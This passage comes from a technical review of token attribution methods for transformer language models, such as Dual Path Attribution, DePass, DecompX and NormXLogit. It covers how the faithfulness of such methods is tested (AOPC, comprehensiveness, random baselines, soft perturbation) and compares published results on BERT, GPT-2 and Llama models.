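The method runs the model once and stores its activations. It then carries the target direction backwards through the model. At each block, it passes the direction back through the block's paths and adds the weighted results to the direction. The feed-forward paths are the gate and the up projection, each with a weight of one half. In attention, the value path has a weight of one half, and the query and key paths have a quarter each. The query and key paths use the softmax rule from AttnLRP. At the embeddings, a token's score is the dot product of its input vector with the resulting direction at its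 position.

Dual Path Attribution needs only one forward and one backward pass for any number of tokens, which saves a lot of time on long texts. On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Jantsch and colleagues measured 5 seconds for a set of short factual prompts, compared with 15 seconds for DePass. On SQuAD v2.0, where each question comes with a passage, Dual Path Attribution took 129 seconds and DePass took 5,452. Peak memory was similar, at 17.5 GB for Dual Path Attribution and 17.2 GB for DePass, because Dual Path Attribution has to store activations from the forward pass and DePass can process its parts in batches.

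Its scores were also more faithful in the test that Jantsch and colleagues applied to rollout. That test compares keeping the highest-scored tokens with removing them, and higher values are better.

| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Short facts | SQuAD v2.0 | Film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dual Path Attribution | 28.1 | 74.8 | 30.2 |
| DePass | 16.3 | 59.2 | −15.8 |

Dual Path Attribution had the highest total of the methods tested on each dataset, although simple attention scores were slightly better on two datasets at finding tokens whose removal hurts the prediction. DePass differs from Dual Path Attribution in its feed-forward rule as well as in its fixed attention weights, so the gap between the two methods doesn't isolate the value of crediting queries and keys.

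Jantsch and colleagues also varied the weights of the paths. On the factual prompts, token scores were most faithful when the value and up-projection paths had 50 to 70% of the weight, and less faithful when they had all of it. This supports giving steering some credit, but the main sweep changed the weights for attention and the feed-forward gates together, so part of the benefit may come from the gates.

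The drawback is that the method does not fully conserve credit. Jantsch and colleagues report that each layer loses about 2.3% of the credit through the softmax rule, which they describe as small. Over the 32 layers of Llama-3.1-8B, the loss would total about 74%, which agrees with the normalised gap of 0.73 that they measured between the input scores and the logit. The token scores therefore seem to add up to only about a quarter of the logit. They can still rank tokens well, but it would be wrong to read them as shares of the prediction.

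Explaining a single logit also misses components that help the correct answer by lowering its competitors' logits. Jantsch and colleagues encountered this when they ranked attention heads and neurons on prompts such as "Lee gave a grape to", where the model must name the other person mentioned earlier. Attributing the probability would include the competitors, but the gradient through the final softmax almost vanishes when the model is very confident. Starting the backward pass from $u_w - u_f$ avoids the vanishing gradient and takes no more computation than explaining one logit, though it covers only the competitor the user chose.

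## Testing whether the scores are faithful

Signed scores that add up to a logit can still credit the wrong tokens. Testing a method therefore means first checking that the code implements it correctly, then changing the input to see whether the model depends on the high-scoring tokens.

### Checking that the scores add up

Checking that the token scores and any bias entry add up to the model's logit catches coding mistakes, as it does for the parts within a layer. In relevance propagation, the biases absorb part of the total, so *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* suggests setting all the model's biases to zero for this check. The token scores alone should then add up to the logit.

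This check can't be used for methods that lose credit by design, such as AttnLRP. One alternative is to run the code on a model simple enough that the correct contributions are known. Nguyen (2026) did this for integrated gradients with a linear model in *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models*, and the code reproduced the correct contributions with a relative error below $10^{-5}$. A linear model has no attention, though, so this test covers only part of the code that a transformer needs.

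Even a method that assigned the whole logit to the first token would pass the completeness check. Nguyen also found scores that failed the check but ranked tokens better than chance, in a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through a few of many feed-forward blocks. Integrated gradients scores missed the change in the logit by a median of 47% even with 200 steps, yet their ranking of tokens beat random rankings in a deletion test for 91% of the predicted tokens. Across questions, the size of the completeness error had a rank correlation of only −0.26 with the deletion result.

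### Masking the highest-scored tokens

Suppose the predicted class has a probability of 0.90 for the full text, and masking a growing share of the highest-scored tokens lowers it as follows:

| Tokens masked | Probability | Drop from 0.90 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| 20% | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| 30% | 0.35 | 0.55 |

The AOPC is the mean drop, $(0.30 + 0.50 + 0.55)/3 = 0.45$. Researchers then average the AOPC over many texts. Stopping at 10% would have given 0.30, so AOPC values are comparable only when researchers mask the same percentages of tokens.

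The ranking can use signed or absolute scores. *Behind the [MASK]* (2026), which tests explanations of a dementia classifier, uses both. Signed scores suit AOPC better, because masking a token that counts against the predicted class should raise that class's probability. Absolute scores are useful for finding which tokens move the prediction in either direction.

Contribution vectors usually explain a logit, whereas AOPC measures a probability. When a model is almost certain, the logit can fall a long way before the probability changes noticeably. Nguyen also found that integrated gradients ranked the prompt tokens differently when explaining the logit and the probability of the same token, with a correlation of 0.62 between the two rankings. The masking test is therefore worth repeating with the logit. Modarressi and colleagues also report accuracy after masking, which changes only when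 the model switches to another class.

#### Comprehensiveness and sufficiency

DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, a benchmark of seven datasets with human-marked evidence, proposed two related measures for a set $r$ of selected tokens:

$$\text{comprehensiveness} = p(\hat y \mid x) - p(\hat y \mid x \setminus r), \qquad \text{sufficiency} = p(\hat y \mid x) - p(\hat y \mid r)$$

Comprehensiveness is the drop after removing the selected tokens, so higher is better. Sufficiency is the drop after keeping only those tokens, so lower is better. The two can disagree when evidence is redundant. If a review contains both "dull" and "tedious" and either word is enough for a negative label, selecting "dull" alone gives good sufficiency but poor comprehensiveness.

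Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues (2024), in *Normalized AOPC*, calculate both measures as AOPC scores, masking from the highest score down for comprehensiveness and from the lowest score up for sufficiency. They showed that neither measure can fairly compare different models. Suppose two linear models each have four inputs, all equal to 1. The first has weights of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, and the second has 0.7, 0.2, 0.1 and 0. Each model's weights are its correct attributions. Masking the first model's inputs from the highest weight down lowers its output by a total of 0.4, then 0.7, 0.9 and 1.0, an average of 0.75. The second model's average is 0.90, which is higher because the model relies on fewer inputs, even though the two explanations are equally faithful.

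Neural networks have the same problem. On one dataset, the highest AOPC that any ordering of the tokens could reach averaged 0.3 for one model and 0.8 for another. Edin and colleagues found eleven studies at leading conferences that had compared AOPC across models anyway. Their remedy is to rescale the score between the lowest and highest values possible for each text and model:

$$\mathrm{NAOPC} = \frac{\mathrm{AOPC} - \mathrm{AOPC}_{\min}}{\mathrm{AOPC}_{\max} - \mathrm{AOPC}_{\min}}$$

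Finding the exact limits of AOPC means trying every ordering of the tokens, and a text of 12 tokens has about 479 million. For longer texts, beam search approximates the limits by keeping only the most promising orderings at each step. For a single text and model, the limits are the same for every attribution method, so ordinary AOPC still ranks the methods correctly.

### Comparing with random tokens

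Removing any tokens tends to change a prediction, so a large drop doesn't show that a method chose the right ones. Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *ICE*, compare each selection with 50 random sets of the same size. They keep the selected tokens, remove or replace the rest, and measure how much of the prediction survives:

$$\frac{s(\text{selected tokens}) - s(\text{empty input})}{s(\text{full text}) - s(\text{empty input})}$$

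In their example, a sentiment model gives "a gorgeous, witty, seductive movie" a score of 0.78, "gorgeous seductive" 0.72, and an empty input 0.50, so the two words preserve $0.22/0.28$, or 79%, of the signal. If they preserve more of it than 46 of the 50 random sets, the win rate is 92%. This is weak evidence on one text, because the p-value under the test that Basu and Chakraborty use is $(1 + 4)/(50 + 1)$, or about 0.10. The comparison therefore needs many texts.

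They applied the test to attention scores and gradients in seven models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, on four English datasets. In 18 of the 56 combinations that used deletion, the selected tokens had a win rate below 50%, meaning they did worse than random tokens. Raw scores can hide such failures. In a related experiment on steps of written reasoning, Basu and Chakraborty compared raw comprehensiveness with win rates in 120 combinations of model, task and metric. The two measures led to different conclusions in 53 combinations, and in 49 of those the raw score looked good but the win rate did not. In one case, the raw score was 0.95 and the win rate was 19%.

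A fair random baseline must choose from the same tokens as the method. Masking tests leave special tokens in place because a BERT classifier can't work without its start token. A method can therefore assign far too much credit to these tokens without lowering its AOPC. The researcher should exclude special tokens from the ranking, calculate the percentages over the remaining tokens, and check the special tokens' scores separately.

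### What to put in place of a token

Deleting tokens leaves fragments such as "gorgeous seductive", which are unlike the text the model was trained on, so the prediction may change because the input is unfamiliar or because evidence was removed. Modarressi and colleagues instead replaced tokens with BERT's mask token, which appeared in its pre-training inputs. This helps only partly, because pre-training masked at most about 15% of a text and masking tests often mask much more.

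Many text generators have no mask token, so Edin and colleagues used GPT-2's end-of-text token instead. In Basu and Chakraborty's test of GPT-2 on 100 film-review sentences, attention scores had a win rate of 12.9% when tokens were replaced with an "unknown" token and 59.8% when they were deleted. A researcher who tested only with the unknown token would have concluded that attention was far worse than chance.

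Their alternative to deletion is infill, which replaces tokens with ones drawn at random from other texts, after excluding words that indicate a label. This keeps the text at its original length but can change the result completely:

| Win rate of attention scores (%) | Deletion | Infill |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B, inference between sentences | 86.4 | 42.6 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, long film reviews | 71.3 | 91.8 |
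| Qwen 2.5 7B, inference between sentences | 77.3 | 77.5 |

Switching between deletion and infill moved the result across Basu and Chakraborty's 55% threshold for positive evidence in five of 28 combinations of model and dataset. Infill isn't neutral either, because the new words can add evidence of their own. Basu and Chakraborty recommend reporting both tests and treating a gap between the results as uncertainty about the explanation. With BERT, masking can serve as one of the two tests.

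Another approach is to adapt the model to damaged inputs. *How to Explain your Unexplainable Video Anomaly Detector* (2026) summarises the main versions. ROAR retrains the model on inputs with parts removed. ROAD instead fills the gaps with estimated content, because the shape of the removed region can itself reveal the class. F-Fidelity fine-tunes the model on perturbed inputs. Basu and Chakraborty object that fine-tuning means testing a changed model rather than the one in use, which matters when an audit asks how the deployed model reached its answers.

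*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) counts scores as faithful only if they predict the effects of a given kind of change to the input and the model's training included that kind of change. By this standard, deleting tokens from an ordinary text generator's input can't establish faithfulness. The standard is strict, but it explains why results from a model that wasn't trained on inputs with gaps deserve less weight.

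### Tests against known evidence

Ferrando and colleagues tested ALTI-Logit on subject-verb agreement, where the correct attribution is known. In "the keys to the cabinet are", the choice of "are" over "is" should depend on "keys". *A Close Look* uses subject-verb agreement to build a test with 29,000 samples from real text. A grammar parser finds the subject, the attribution method explains the difference between the logits of the two verb forms, and the test checks whether the subject has a high score. The test removes no tokens, so the model never receives an unfamiliar input.

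The result depends on the measure used to score the match. Three of the four measures use the subject's rank or its share of the positive scores, and they gave largely similar results. The fourth requires a positive score for the subject and a zero or negative score for every other token. On this measure, the methods that were best at finding the subject did worse than random scores. This requirement was probably wrong, because a model can reasonably use other words as supporting evidence.

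Errors in the "known" evidence matter just as much. Ferrando and colleagues had marked the first subject in each sentence, which was sometimes the subject of another verb. With the correct subjects marked, the same measure for ALTI-Logit on the small GPT-2 model rose from about 0.60 to 0.81. Random baselines are needed here too, because random scores placed the subject among the top two tokens in 8% of cases for BERT but 28% for GPT-2.

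The test assumes that the model relies on the subject, but it might get the grammatical number from "these" or from an earlier verb. *A Close Look* counts only sentences where the model preferred the right form, which excludes obvious failures but not correct answers based on other cues. Artificial tasks give more control. For instance, one can plant a made-up word in the training texts that determines the label, confirm that the model has learned to use it, and check whether that word gets the highest score. Such a word is probably easier to find than evidence spread over a whole sentence, so passing this test is only a minimum requirement.

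### Agreement with gradients or people

Agreement with gradient scores is weaker evidence of faithfulness, because two attribution methods can make the same mistake. In the subject-verb test, gradient size was barely better than random at finding the subject in Llama 3.2 models, so close agreement with it there would have been evidence against a method.

Scores that agree with human judgments are plausible but not necessarily faithful, and the two properties can be almost unrelated. Basu and Chakraborty measured the overlap between human and machine selections for three models on about 400 texts each. For every model, the correlation between this overlap and the win rate was below 0.04 in absolute value. A sample of that size could miss a correlation below about 0.14, but a correlation that weak would still make human agreement a poor substitute for a faithfulness test. The subject-verb test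 also relies on human knowledge of grammar, but it is stronger because the model's correct choice of verb gives some reason to think it used the subject.

### Soft perturbation

Masking tests rank tokens by score but don't account for how far apart the scores are. In 2024, Zhao and Shan proposed soft perturbation, which uses the scores as probabilities. If a token's score is 0.9, the test keeps its input vector with a probability of 0.9 and otherwise sets it to zero. The test then measures the Hellinger distance between the model's next-token probabilities before and after the change, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no overlap.

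Let $\Delta_{\text{keep}}$ be the distance when high scores make tokens more likely to stay, $\Delta_{\text{drop}}$ the distance when high scores make them more likely to go, and $\Delta_0$ the distance when every input vector is zero. The two measures are

$$\text{Soft-NS} = \frac{\max(0,\; \Delta_0 - \Delta_{\text{keep}})}{\Delta_0}, \qquad \text{Soft-NC} = \frac{\Delta_{\text{drop}}}{\Delta_0}$$

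Soft-NS corresponds to sufficiency and Soft-NC to comprehensiveness, and higher is better for both.

Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, found that these measures tend to favor methods that give larger scores. Scores of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3 keep 1.8 of three words on average. Halving them keeps only 0.9 words, although the ranking and proportions stay the same. The larger scores will usually get a better Soft-NS just because the model sees more of the text. On long film reviews with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, random scores kept 80 words on average, while several gradient methods kept 18 to 21. The random scores had a better Soft-NS than every established method in the comparison.

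#### Fixing the share that stays

Huang and Chan's correction raises every score to a power $\alpha$, chosen separately for each set of scores so that the average equals a fixed share $\pi$:

$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} s_i^{\alpha} = \pi$$

Here $m$ is the number of tokens. For $\pi = 0.5$, the two sets of scores in the example become:

| Original scores | Words kept before | $\alpha$ | Corrected scores | Words kept after |
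|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9, 0.6, 0.3 | 1.8 | 1.47 | 0.86, 0.47, 0.17 | 1.5 |
| 0.45, 0.3, 0.15 | 0.9 | 0.56 | 0.64, 0.51, 0.35 | 1.5 |

Both sets now keep the same number of words on average. The test covers shares from 5% to 95%, with 15 random samples for each share, and the reported result is the area under the curve.

The correction removes the bias in quantity, but the results still depend partly on scale. The second set is now much flatter than the first, even though the original scores had the same proportions. Dividing each method's scores by its own highest score before applying the power would remove this difference. Signed scores must also be converted to values between 0 and 1, the only values the test accepts. Setting negative scores to zero limits how much text can be kept, because zero stays zero at any positive power. If half the tokens have a score of zero, no value of $\alpha$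 can keep more than half the text.

Soft-NC can also exceed 1. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about passages, random scores had an area of 1.89 with Llama because zeroing part of the text moved the output further than zeroing all of it. Such large values can dominate an average over datasets. Huang and Chan acknowledge that partly zeroed inputs may still differ from natural text, so soft perturbation doesn't solve the problem of unfamiliar inputs either.

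### Recomputing attention or holding it fixed

When the test removes a token, the model normally recomputes its attention weights for the changed text. Huang and Chan call this dynamic routing. In their other version, fixed routing, they reuse the attention weights from the original text, so removing a token takes away only the content it supplied.

In the earlier example of a token that steers attention, methods with fixed attention weights assign the head's whole effect of 1.8 to P and nothing to R. Suppose the test sets R's vector to zero:

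| Routing | P's weight without R | Head's effect on the logit | Change due to R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 0.9 | 1.8 | 0 |
| Dynamic | 0.5 | 1.0 | −0.8 |

R's score of zero looks correct under fixed routing but wrong under dynamic routing. Fixed routing therefore tests whether a method such as DecompX or DePass traced the content correctly, given where the model attended. A method can still fail this test, because the model recomputes its normalisation and feed-forward networks while the method holds their multipliers constant. A poor result would point to those steps or to how the method combines layers.

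Dynamic routing tests what the prediction depends on in ordinary use, including how tokens steer attention. If a method does well under fixed routing and badly under dynamic routing, a likely cause is that it doesn't credit queries and keys. The comparison is imperfect because fixed routing combines the attention pattern of one text with the content of another, a combination that didn't occur in training. Huang and Chan ran both tests on gradient methods, raw attention, value zeroing and others, but not on methods that carry contribution vectors through the layers.

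### Which tokens count as input in generated text

A text generator predicts each token from the prompt and its own earlier output. Nguyen gives the example of a model that translates "The dog is black" as "Le chien est noir", where the inputs for predicting "noir" are the English sentence and "Le chien est". Someone who wants to know why the model chose "noir" next should score both, but someone looking for the English word it came from should score only the prompt.

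Nguyen used integrated gradients to measure attribution on 120 short factual questions. The model's own earlier output received 29% of the total attribution, the question 25%, the system prompt 10%, and the chat template's tokens the remaining 36%. Nguyen uses the term "self-attribution fallacy" for reading such a result as evidence that the prompt mattered little. This mistake could lead someone investigating a false statement in a summary to blame the model's own wording when the cause is in the source document.

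Restricting the scores to the prompt can also change their order. When Nguyen held the earlier output fixed and attributed only to the prompt, the new ranking of prompt tokens had a correlation of 0.63 with the old one, and nearly half of the top five tokens changed. Contribution vectors avoid this change because every multiplier comes from the ordinary run, so leaving the generated tokens out of the list doesn't alter the prompt tokens' scores. The prompt tokens' scores then add up to only part of the logit.

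The test should mask only the tokens eligible for a score, leave everything else in place, and measure the probability of the original output. For "noir", the test would mask "black" in the prompt, keep "Le chien est", and record how far the probability of "noir" falls. Letting the model write a new translation would test something else, because the new sentence might not contain "noir".

Holding the earlier output fixed can hide the prompt's influence when an answer repeats a word. If the model has already written "noir", it can copy the word the second time, so masking "black" may have little effect on the second "noir". Explaining the whole answer avoids this because its log-probability is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities, including that of the first "noir", which still depended on the prompt.

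## How the methods compare with raw attention and with gradients

Most published tests of contribution vectors leave out raw attention weights, the scores that the vectors were meant to improve on. They usually compare a new method with rollout, gradients or an earlier vector method. In the tests that did include raw attention, it performed clearly worse on translation models but surprisingly well on some Llama-class models.

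### Fine-tuned BERT classifiers

The early comparisons used rollout to represent attention. In the token-removal test of Ferrando and colleagues, GlobEnc and ALTI both did much better than rollout on BERT. But much of rollout's poor performance on BERT comes from giving attention and the residual connection equal weight, so beating rollout is poor evidence that a method would also beat plain attention weights.

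Modarressi and colleagues compared DecompX with the other vector methods and two gradient methods, using BERT-base models fine-tuned on four datasets. They measured AOPC by masking the highest-scored tokens first. The last row shows results for the version of DecompX that ignores the classification head and scores tokens by the length of their final vectors.

| AOPC (higher is better) | SST-2 | MNLI | QNLI | HateXplain |
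|---|---|---|---|---|
| DecompX | 0.627 | 0.703 | 0.453 | 0.612 |
| ALTI | 0.416 | 0.515 | 0.355 | 0.469 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.340 | 0.579 | 0.381 | 0.445 |
| Gradient × input | 0.310 | 0.544 | 0.366 | 0.433 |
| GlobEnc | 0.307 | 0.498 | 0.342 | 0.401 |
| DecompX, lengths only | 0.288 | 0.591 | 0.380 | 0.435 |

The full version of DecompX performed best on every dataset when the researchers masked the top-scored tokens. It also performed best when they kept only those tokens. With 10% of the tokens left in each SST-2 sentence, accuracy fell from 92.9% by 2.6 percentage points for DecompX, 7.3 for the next-best vector method and 15.6 for the best gradient method.

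The main results don't include raw attention or rollout. DecompX beat GlobEnc and ALTI, which had both beaten rollout, so it would probably beat rollout on BERT too. Neither group tested plain attention weights, so how far DecompX would beat them is unknown.

DecompX's lead over gradients is also less secure than it appears in the table. Modarressi and colleagues scored each token by the length of its gradient vector, so the gradient scores had no sign, while DecompX's did. This puts the gradient scores at the same disadvantage on AOPC as the lengths of contribution vectors. When DecompX is also scored by length, it beats integrated gradients on MNLI, ties on QNLI and loses on the other two datasets.

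That comparison is a little unfair to DecompX, since the gradients still reflect the classification head. Even so, a good part of DecompX's advantage may come from having a signed score for the predicted class. Integrated gradients can also produce signed scores if the entries of each token's attribution vector are summed instead of taking the vector's length. Testing that version with more than the ten or so steps used here would better show what vector propagation adds.

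The same researchers repeated the masking test with RoBERTa on SST-2 and MNLI and included value zeroing, which did poorly once they combined its scores across layers. Mohebbi and colleagues reported better results for it, but they judged it by removing one word at a time. Modarressi and colleagues object that this test misses redundant evidence, such as two adjectives that would each be enough for a positive label. The same objection applies to the single-word replacements with which Abnar and Zuidema tested rollout.

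### A much cheaper score

Carrying a vector for every pair of tokens through a model is expensive, so it matters whether something simpler does nearly as well. Abbasi, Modarres and Pilehvar (2025), in *NormXLogit*, proposed a score that needs only the model's ordinary run:

$$\text{score}_i = \|x_i^{0}\| \times \mathrm{head}_c(x_i^{L})$$

Here $x_i^0$ is the token's input embedding, $x_i^L$ is the vector at its position after the last layer, and $\mathrm{head}_c$ is the logit that the classification head gives class $c$. In BERT the head normally receives only the start token's vector. NormXLogit applies the head at every position and multiplies each logit by the norm of the token's input embedding, which tends to be larger for rarer words.

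The method assumes that the final vector at each position still mostly represents the input token at that position. Abbasi and colleagues justify this by the strength of the residual connection in a single layer. The assumption is doubtful over twelve layers, because a little mixing in each layer accumulates. The scores also don't sum to the model's logit, so they can only rank tokens.

They tested it with BERT-base and Llama 2 7B, among other models, masking tokens in BERT and deleting them in Llama. The figures are again average drops in the predicted class's probability:

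| Score | BERT, SST-2 | BERT, MNLI | BERT, QNLI | Llama 2, SST-2 | Llama 2, MNLI | Llama 2, QNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DecompX | 0.574 | 0.585 | 0.460 | – | – | – |
| NormXLogit | 0.423 | 0.556 | 0.402 | 0.341 | 0.519 | 0.363 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.367 | 0.466 | 0.364 | 0.220 | 0.448 | 0.336 |
| Embedding length alone | 0.311 | 0.393 | 0.304 | 0.299 | 0.420 | 0.272 |
| Random | 0.245 | 0.361 | 0.273 | 0.256 | 0.421 | 0.284 |

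DecompX did best on all three BERT tasks, though its lead on MNLI was only 0.029. One of the researchers who ran the comparison had also worked on DecompX, so they are less likely to have tested an unfairly weak version of it. They didn't run DecompX on Llama 2 because the published method covers BERT-style models.

On SST-2 with Llama 2, integrated gradients and the other two gradient methods did worse than random. The length of the embedding, which does not depend on the model's prediction, beat all three. NormXLogit therefore outperformed weak baselines on this test. The gradient scores were again unsigned, and the comparison did not include raw attention.

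NormXLogit beat DecompX on STS-B, where the model rates how similar two sentences are. After masking, the correlation between the model's ratings and the correct ones (lower is better) averaged 0.281 for NormXLogit and 0.336 for DecompX. But Abbasi and colleagues used the weaker version of DecompX, which ranks tokens by the length of their final vectors. Their reason was that this task has no classification head, but it has a regression head, which DecompX could split in the same way as a classification head.

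NormXLogit is only slightly faster than DecompX on short texts. At 40 tokens, NormXLogit took 0.36 seconds and DecompX took 0.39. At 512 tokens, NormXLogit still took 0.36 seconds but DecompX took 2.36, and the gap in memory was much larger. NormXLogit did worse than the gradient methods in the test that kept only the highest-scored tokens. Abbasi and colleagues suggest that this is because it finds words that matter in context, which lose their effect when the context is removed.

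Another experiment used RoBERTa and sentences in which one known word determines the correct form of another. For example, "sister" determines the form of "writes" in "The sister of doctors writes". In almost every layer, NormXLogit gave the determining word a larger share of its scores than GlobEnc, ALTI and value zeroing did. However, NormXLogit did even better when used to explain the word "plural", which was not one of the words the model had to choose between. A score can evidently find the grammatically important word without explaining the model's choice, so NormXLogit's advantage over the other methods is weak evidence of faithfulness.

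### Subject-verb agreement in six models

*A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* has the widest comparison across architectures. It tests ALTI-Logit, two versions of relevance propagation (LRP and AttnLRP) and two gradient scores on BERT, GPT-2 and Llama 3.2. The main measure is how often the verb's subject is among the two highest-scored tokens.

| Subject in top two (%) | BERT-base | BERT-large | GPT-2 small | GPT-2 XL | Llama 3.2 1B | Llama 3.2 3B |
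|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALTI-Logit | – | – | 86.7 | 88.5 | 69.0 | 61.4 |
| LRP | 68.8 | 56.0 | 73.8 | 82.3 | 69.0 | 74.7 |
| AttnLRP | 77.5 | 64.1 | 70.5 | 77.9 | 88.4 | 88.5 |
| Gradient size | 77.5 | 55.5 | 59.2 | 57.9 | 28.3 | 27.5 |
| Gradient × input | 29.2 | 21.2 | 26.2 | 32.1 | 36.5 | 37.7 |
| Random | 8.0 | 8.0 | 27.7 | 27.7 | 24.1 | 24.1 |

The ranking depends on the model:

- **BERT-base:** AttnLRP and gradient size tie, followed by LRP and then gradient × input.
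- **BERT-large:** AttnLRP leads, LRP is just ahead of gradient size, and gradient × input is last.
- **Both GPT-2 models:** ALTI-Logit leads, followed by LRP, AttnLRP, gradient size and gradient × input.
- **Llama 3.2 1B:** AttnLRP leads by a wide margin, ALTI-Logit and LRP tie, and both gradient scores are far behind.
- **Llama 3.2 3B:** The order is AttnLRP, LRP, ALTI-Logit, gradient × input and gradient size.

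Measuring the subject's exact rank breaks some of the ties. Gradient size then scores slightly higher than AttnLRP on BERT-base (0.718 against 0.705), and ALTI-Logit scores higher than LRP on Llama 3.2 1B (0.623 against 0.533).

The experiment doesn't include DecompX, but LRP is a close substitute because its rules match a forward split with the ratio rule, except for biases and the treatment of Llama's gates. If LRP stands in for DecompX, contribution vectors with fixed attention weights are good at finding the subject in GPT-2, while AttnLRP, which also gives credit to queries and keys, is better in BERT and Llama. *A Close Look* doesn't explain why the order reverses.

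ALTI-Logit's weaker result on Llama may come from scoring the marker that begins the text too highly. In sample heatmaps for the 1B model, it gave high scores to both the subject and this marker. If the marker regularly takes one of the top two places, only one is left for the subject. Excluding special tokens from the ranking would show how much of the gap this explains. *A Close Look* also had to adapt ALTI-Logit to RMSNorm and grouped-query attention, because the method's developers had not covered Llama.

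Gradient size tied for first on BERT-base but was barely better than random on Llama. Gradient results on BERT, including those in the DecompX tests, therefore can't be assumed to hold for Llama-class models.

*A Close Look* also leaves out raw attention and other attention-based methods, because earlier work had found them inferior and because they are not tied to any particular output. The second reason is sound, but the first is weaker for raw attention, since much of the earlier work had tested rollout rather than plain attention weights. Two of the paper's authors also worked on AttnLRP, which makes ALTI-Logit's clear win on GPT-2 more convincing and AttnLRP's win on Llama slightly less so.

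### Raw attention in larger text generators

Hong and colleagues included raw attention when they tested DePass on Llama-2-13b-chat. They compared DePass with three gradient methods, attention averaged over layers, last-layer attention and rollout, using short factual prompts and prompts where the model has to name the right person.

Masking the tokens DePass scored highest lowered the probability of the correct answer much more than masking the other methods' top tokens. Keeping only the highest-scored tokens gave similar results for all the methods, with the attention-based ones slightly ahead. Hong and colleagues think this is because attention keeps the broad structure of the sentence. They report that DePass also did well on Llama-2-7b-chat and on smaller Llama 3.2 and Qwen2 models.

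One of their examples illustrates a limit of attention that no choice of layer can remove. For the prompt "The capital of France is", they explained two possible next words, "Paris" and "known":

| Token | DePass, "Paris" | DePass, "known" | Average attention, either word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start token | −0.30 | 0.09 | 0.30 |
| The | 1.20 | 1.91 | 0.14 |
| capital | 8.94 | 6.00 | 0.14 |
| of | 1.02 | 1.41 | 0.14 |
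| France | 5.06 | 1.80 | 0.14 |
| is | 1.20 | 1.41 | 0.14 |

DePass assigns "France" much more importance for predicting "Paris" than for predicting "known". The attention scores are the same for both words, because the model computes its attention weights before it predicts either one.

The identical values of 0.14 probably understate the differences in attention between tokens. A softmax would produce them from weights of about 0.8 on the start token and 0.04 on each of the others, so the researchers may have applied one to put the scores on a common scale. That would preserve the ranking but shrink the differences. Rollout's scores of 0.35 for the start token and 0.13 for every other token fit the same explanation. Before the softmax, they would be 1 for the start token and almost 0 for the rest, which is the pattern attention sinks should produce in rollout.

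The start token could also affect the masking test. Attention ranks it first, so if the test allows masking it, the first token masked under the attention ranking carries no content. In a prompt of six tokens, it is a large share of what can be masked.

#### A conflicting result

Jantsch and colleagues, who developed a rival to DePass, got nearly the opposite result with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. On their measure, which combines keeping the highest-scored tokens with removing them, the last token's attention, averaged over the model, beat DePass on all three datasets:

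| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct (higher is better) | Short facts | SQuAD v2.0 | Film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average attention | 19.2 | 72.4 | 11.5 |
| DePass | 16.3 | 59.2 | −15.8 |
| Dual Path Attribution | 28.1 | 74.8 | 30.2 |

Part of the disagreement may come from the measure, which gives keeping tokens the same weight as removing them. Hong and colleagues also found attention slightly better when keeping tokens. The models differ as well, and two of the three datasets have longer texts, on which DePass's softmax rule may work less well. But each group found that its own method won, and no independent group has repeated either test, so it remains unsettled whether DePass beats raw attention on Llama-class models. Dual Path Attribution beat raw attention on all three datasets, though only by 2.4 on SQuAD.

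#### Results without a vector method

Huang and Chan compared last-layer attention with value zeroing and several gradient methods on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct. They did not include DecompX, DePass, ALTI-Logit or any other method that splits the model's vectors by input token, so their results are evidence only about how strong raw attention is as a baseline.

In one test they removed tokens from the highest score down, 5% at a time, and recorded how often the predicted label changed:

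| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct (higher is better) | IMDb reviews | SST-2 | BoolQ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value zeroing | 0.262 | 0.346 | 0.249 |
| Last-layer attention | 0.257 | 0.331 | 0.239 |
| Gradient × input | 0.193 | 0.306 | 0.296 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.169 | 0.282 | 0.285 |
| Random | 0.177 | 0.287 | 0.229 |

Attention was clearly better than gradients on both sets of film reviews. On BoolQ, where the model answers a yes-or-no question about a passage, attention was barely better than random and the gradient methods did best. On Mistral, attention had the highest average of all the methods. When the researchers instead added tokens back in order of their scores, attention was close to the best methods on average but again far behind the gradient methods on BoolQ.

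Value zeroing did well here but poorly on RoBERTa, though the tests differ in model, data and how they remove tokens. It was also by far the slowest method here, taking 45 seconds per film review, compared with 0.3 seconds for attention and 0.6 for gradient × input.

The results under soft perturbation were less clear because raw attention's performance relative to the other methods depended on one dataset, BoolQ. With the share of retained text held equal, raw attention averaged 0.638 on comprehensiveness across both models and five datasets, almost the same as random scores at 0.639. BoolQ dominates those averages because its values on one of the models are several times larger than most of the others. Without BoolQ, raw attention averaged 0.542, second only to value zeroing at 0.548, and random scores averaged 0.513.

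The results for Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct favour attention more strongly. Attention had the best average sufficiency (0.619, against 0.510 for random scores) and the second-best average comprehensiveness (0.416, against 0.420 for Grad-ELLM, the method Huang and Chan propose).

Grad-ELLM is the closest method in their experiments to a contribution vector. It multiplies each token's value vector by a weight, takes the dot product with the gradient of the logit, and sets negative results to zero. The weight comes from the match between query and key, without the softmax. The researchers also tried a version with the ordinary attention weights, which adds the value vector and a direction to raw attention. In the removal test, this version averaged 0.284 on Llama, against 0.276 for raw attention, but 0.270 on Mistral, against 0.302. It did worse than raw attention on both models in the test that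 adds tokens back.

Including the value vectors did not reliably improve on the attention weights alone, even though the mathematical case for including them is strong. One likely reason is that the method treats the vector at each position as belonging entirely to that position's token, which is no longer true in late layers. The comparison also gives Grad-ELLM an advantage over attention, because Huang and Chan chose the number of layers separately for each model and dataset based on the results.

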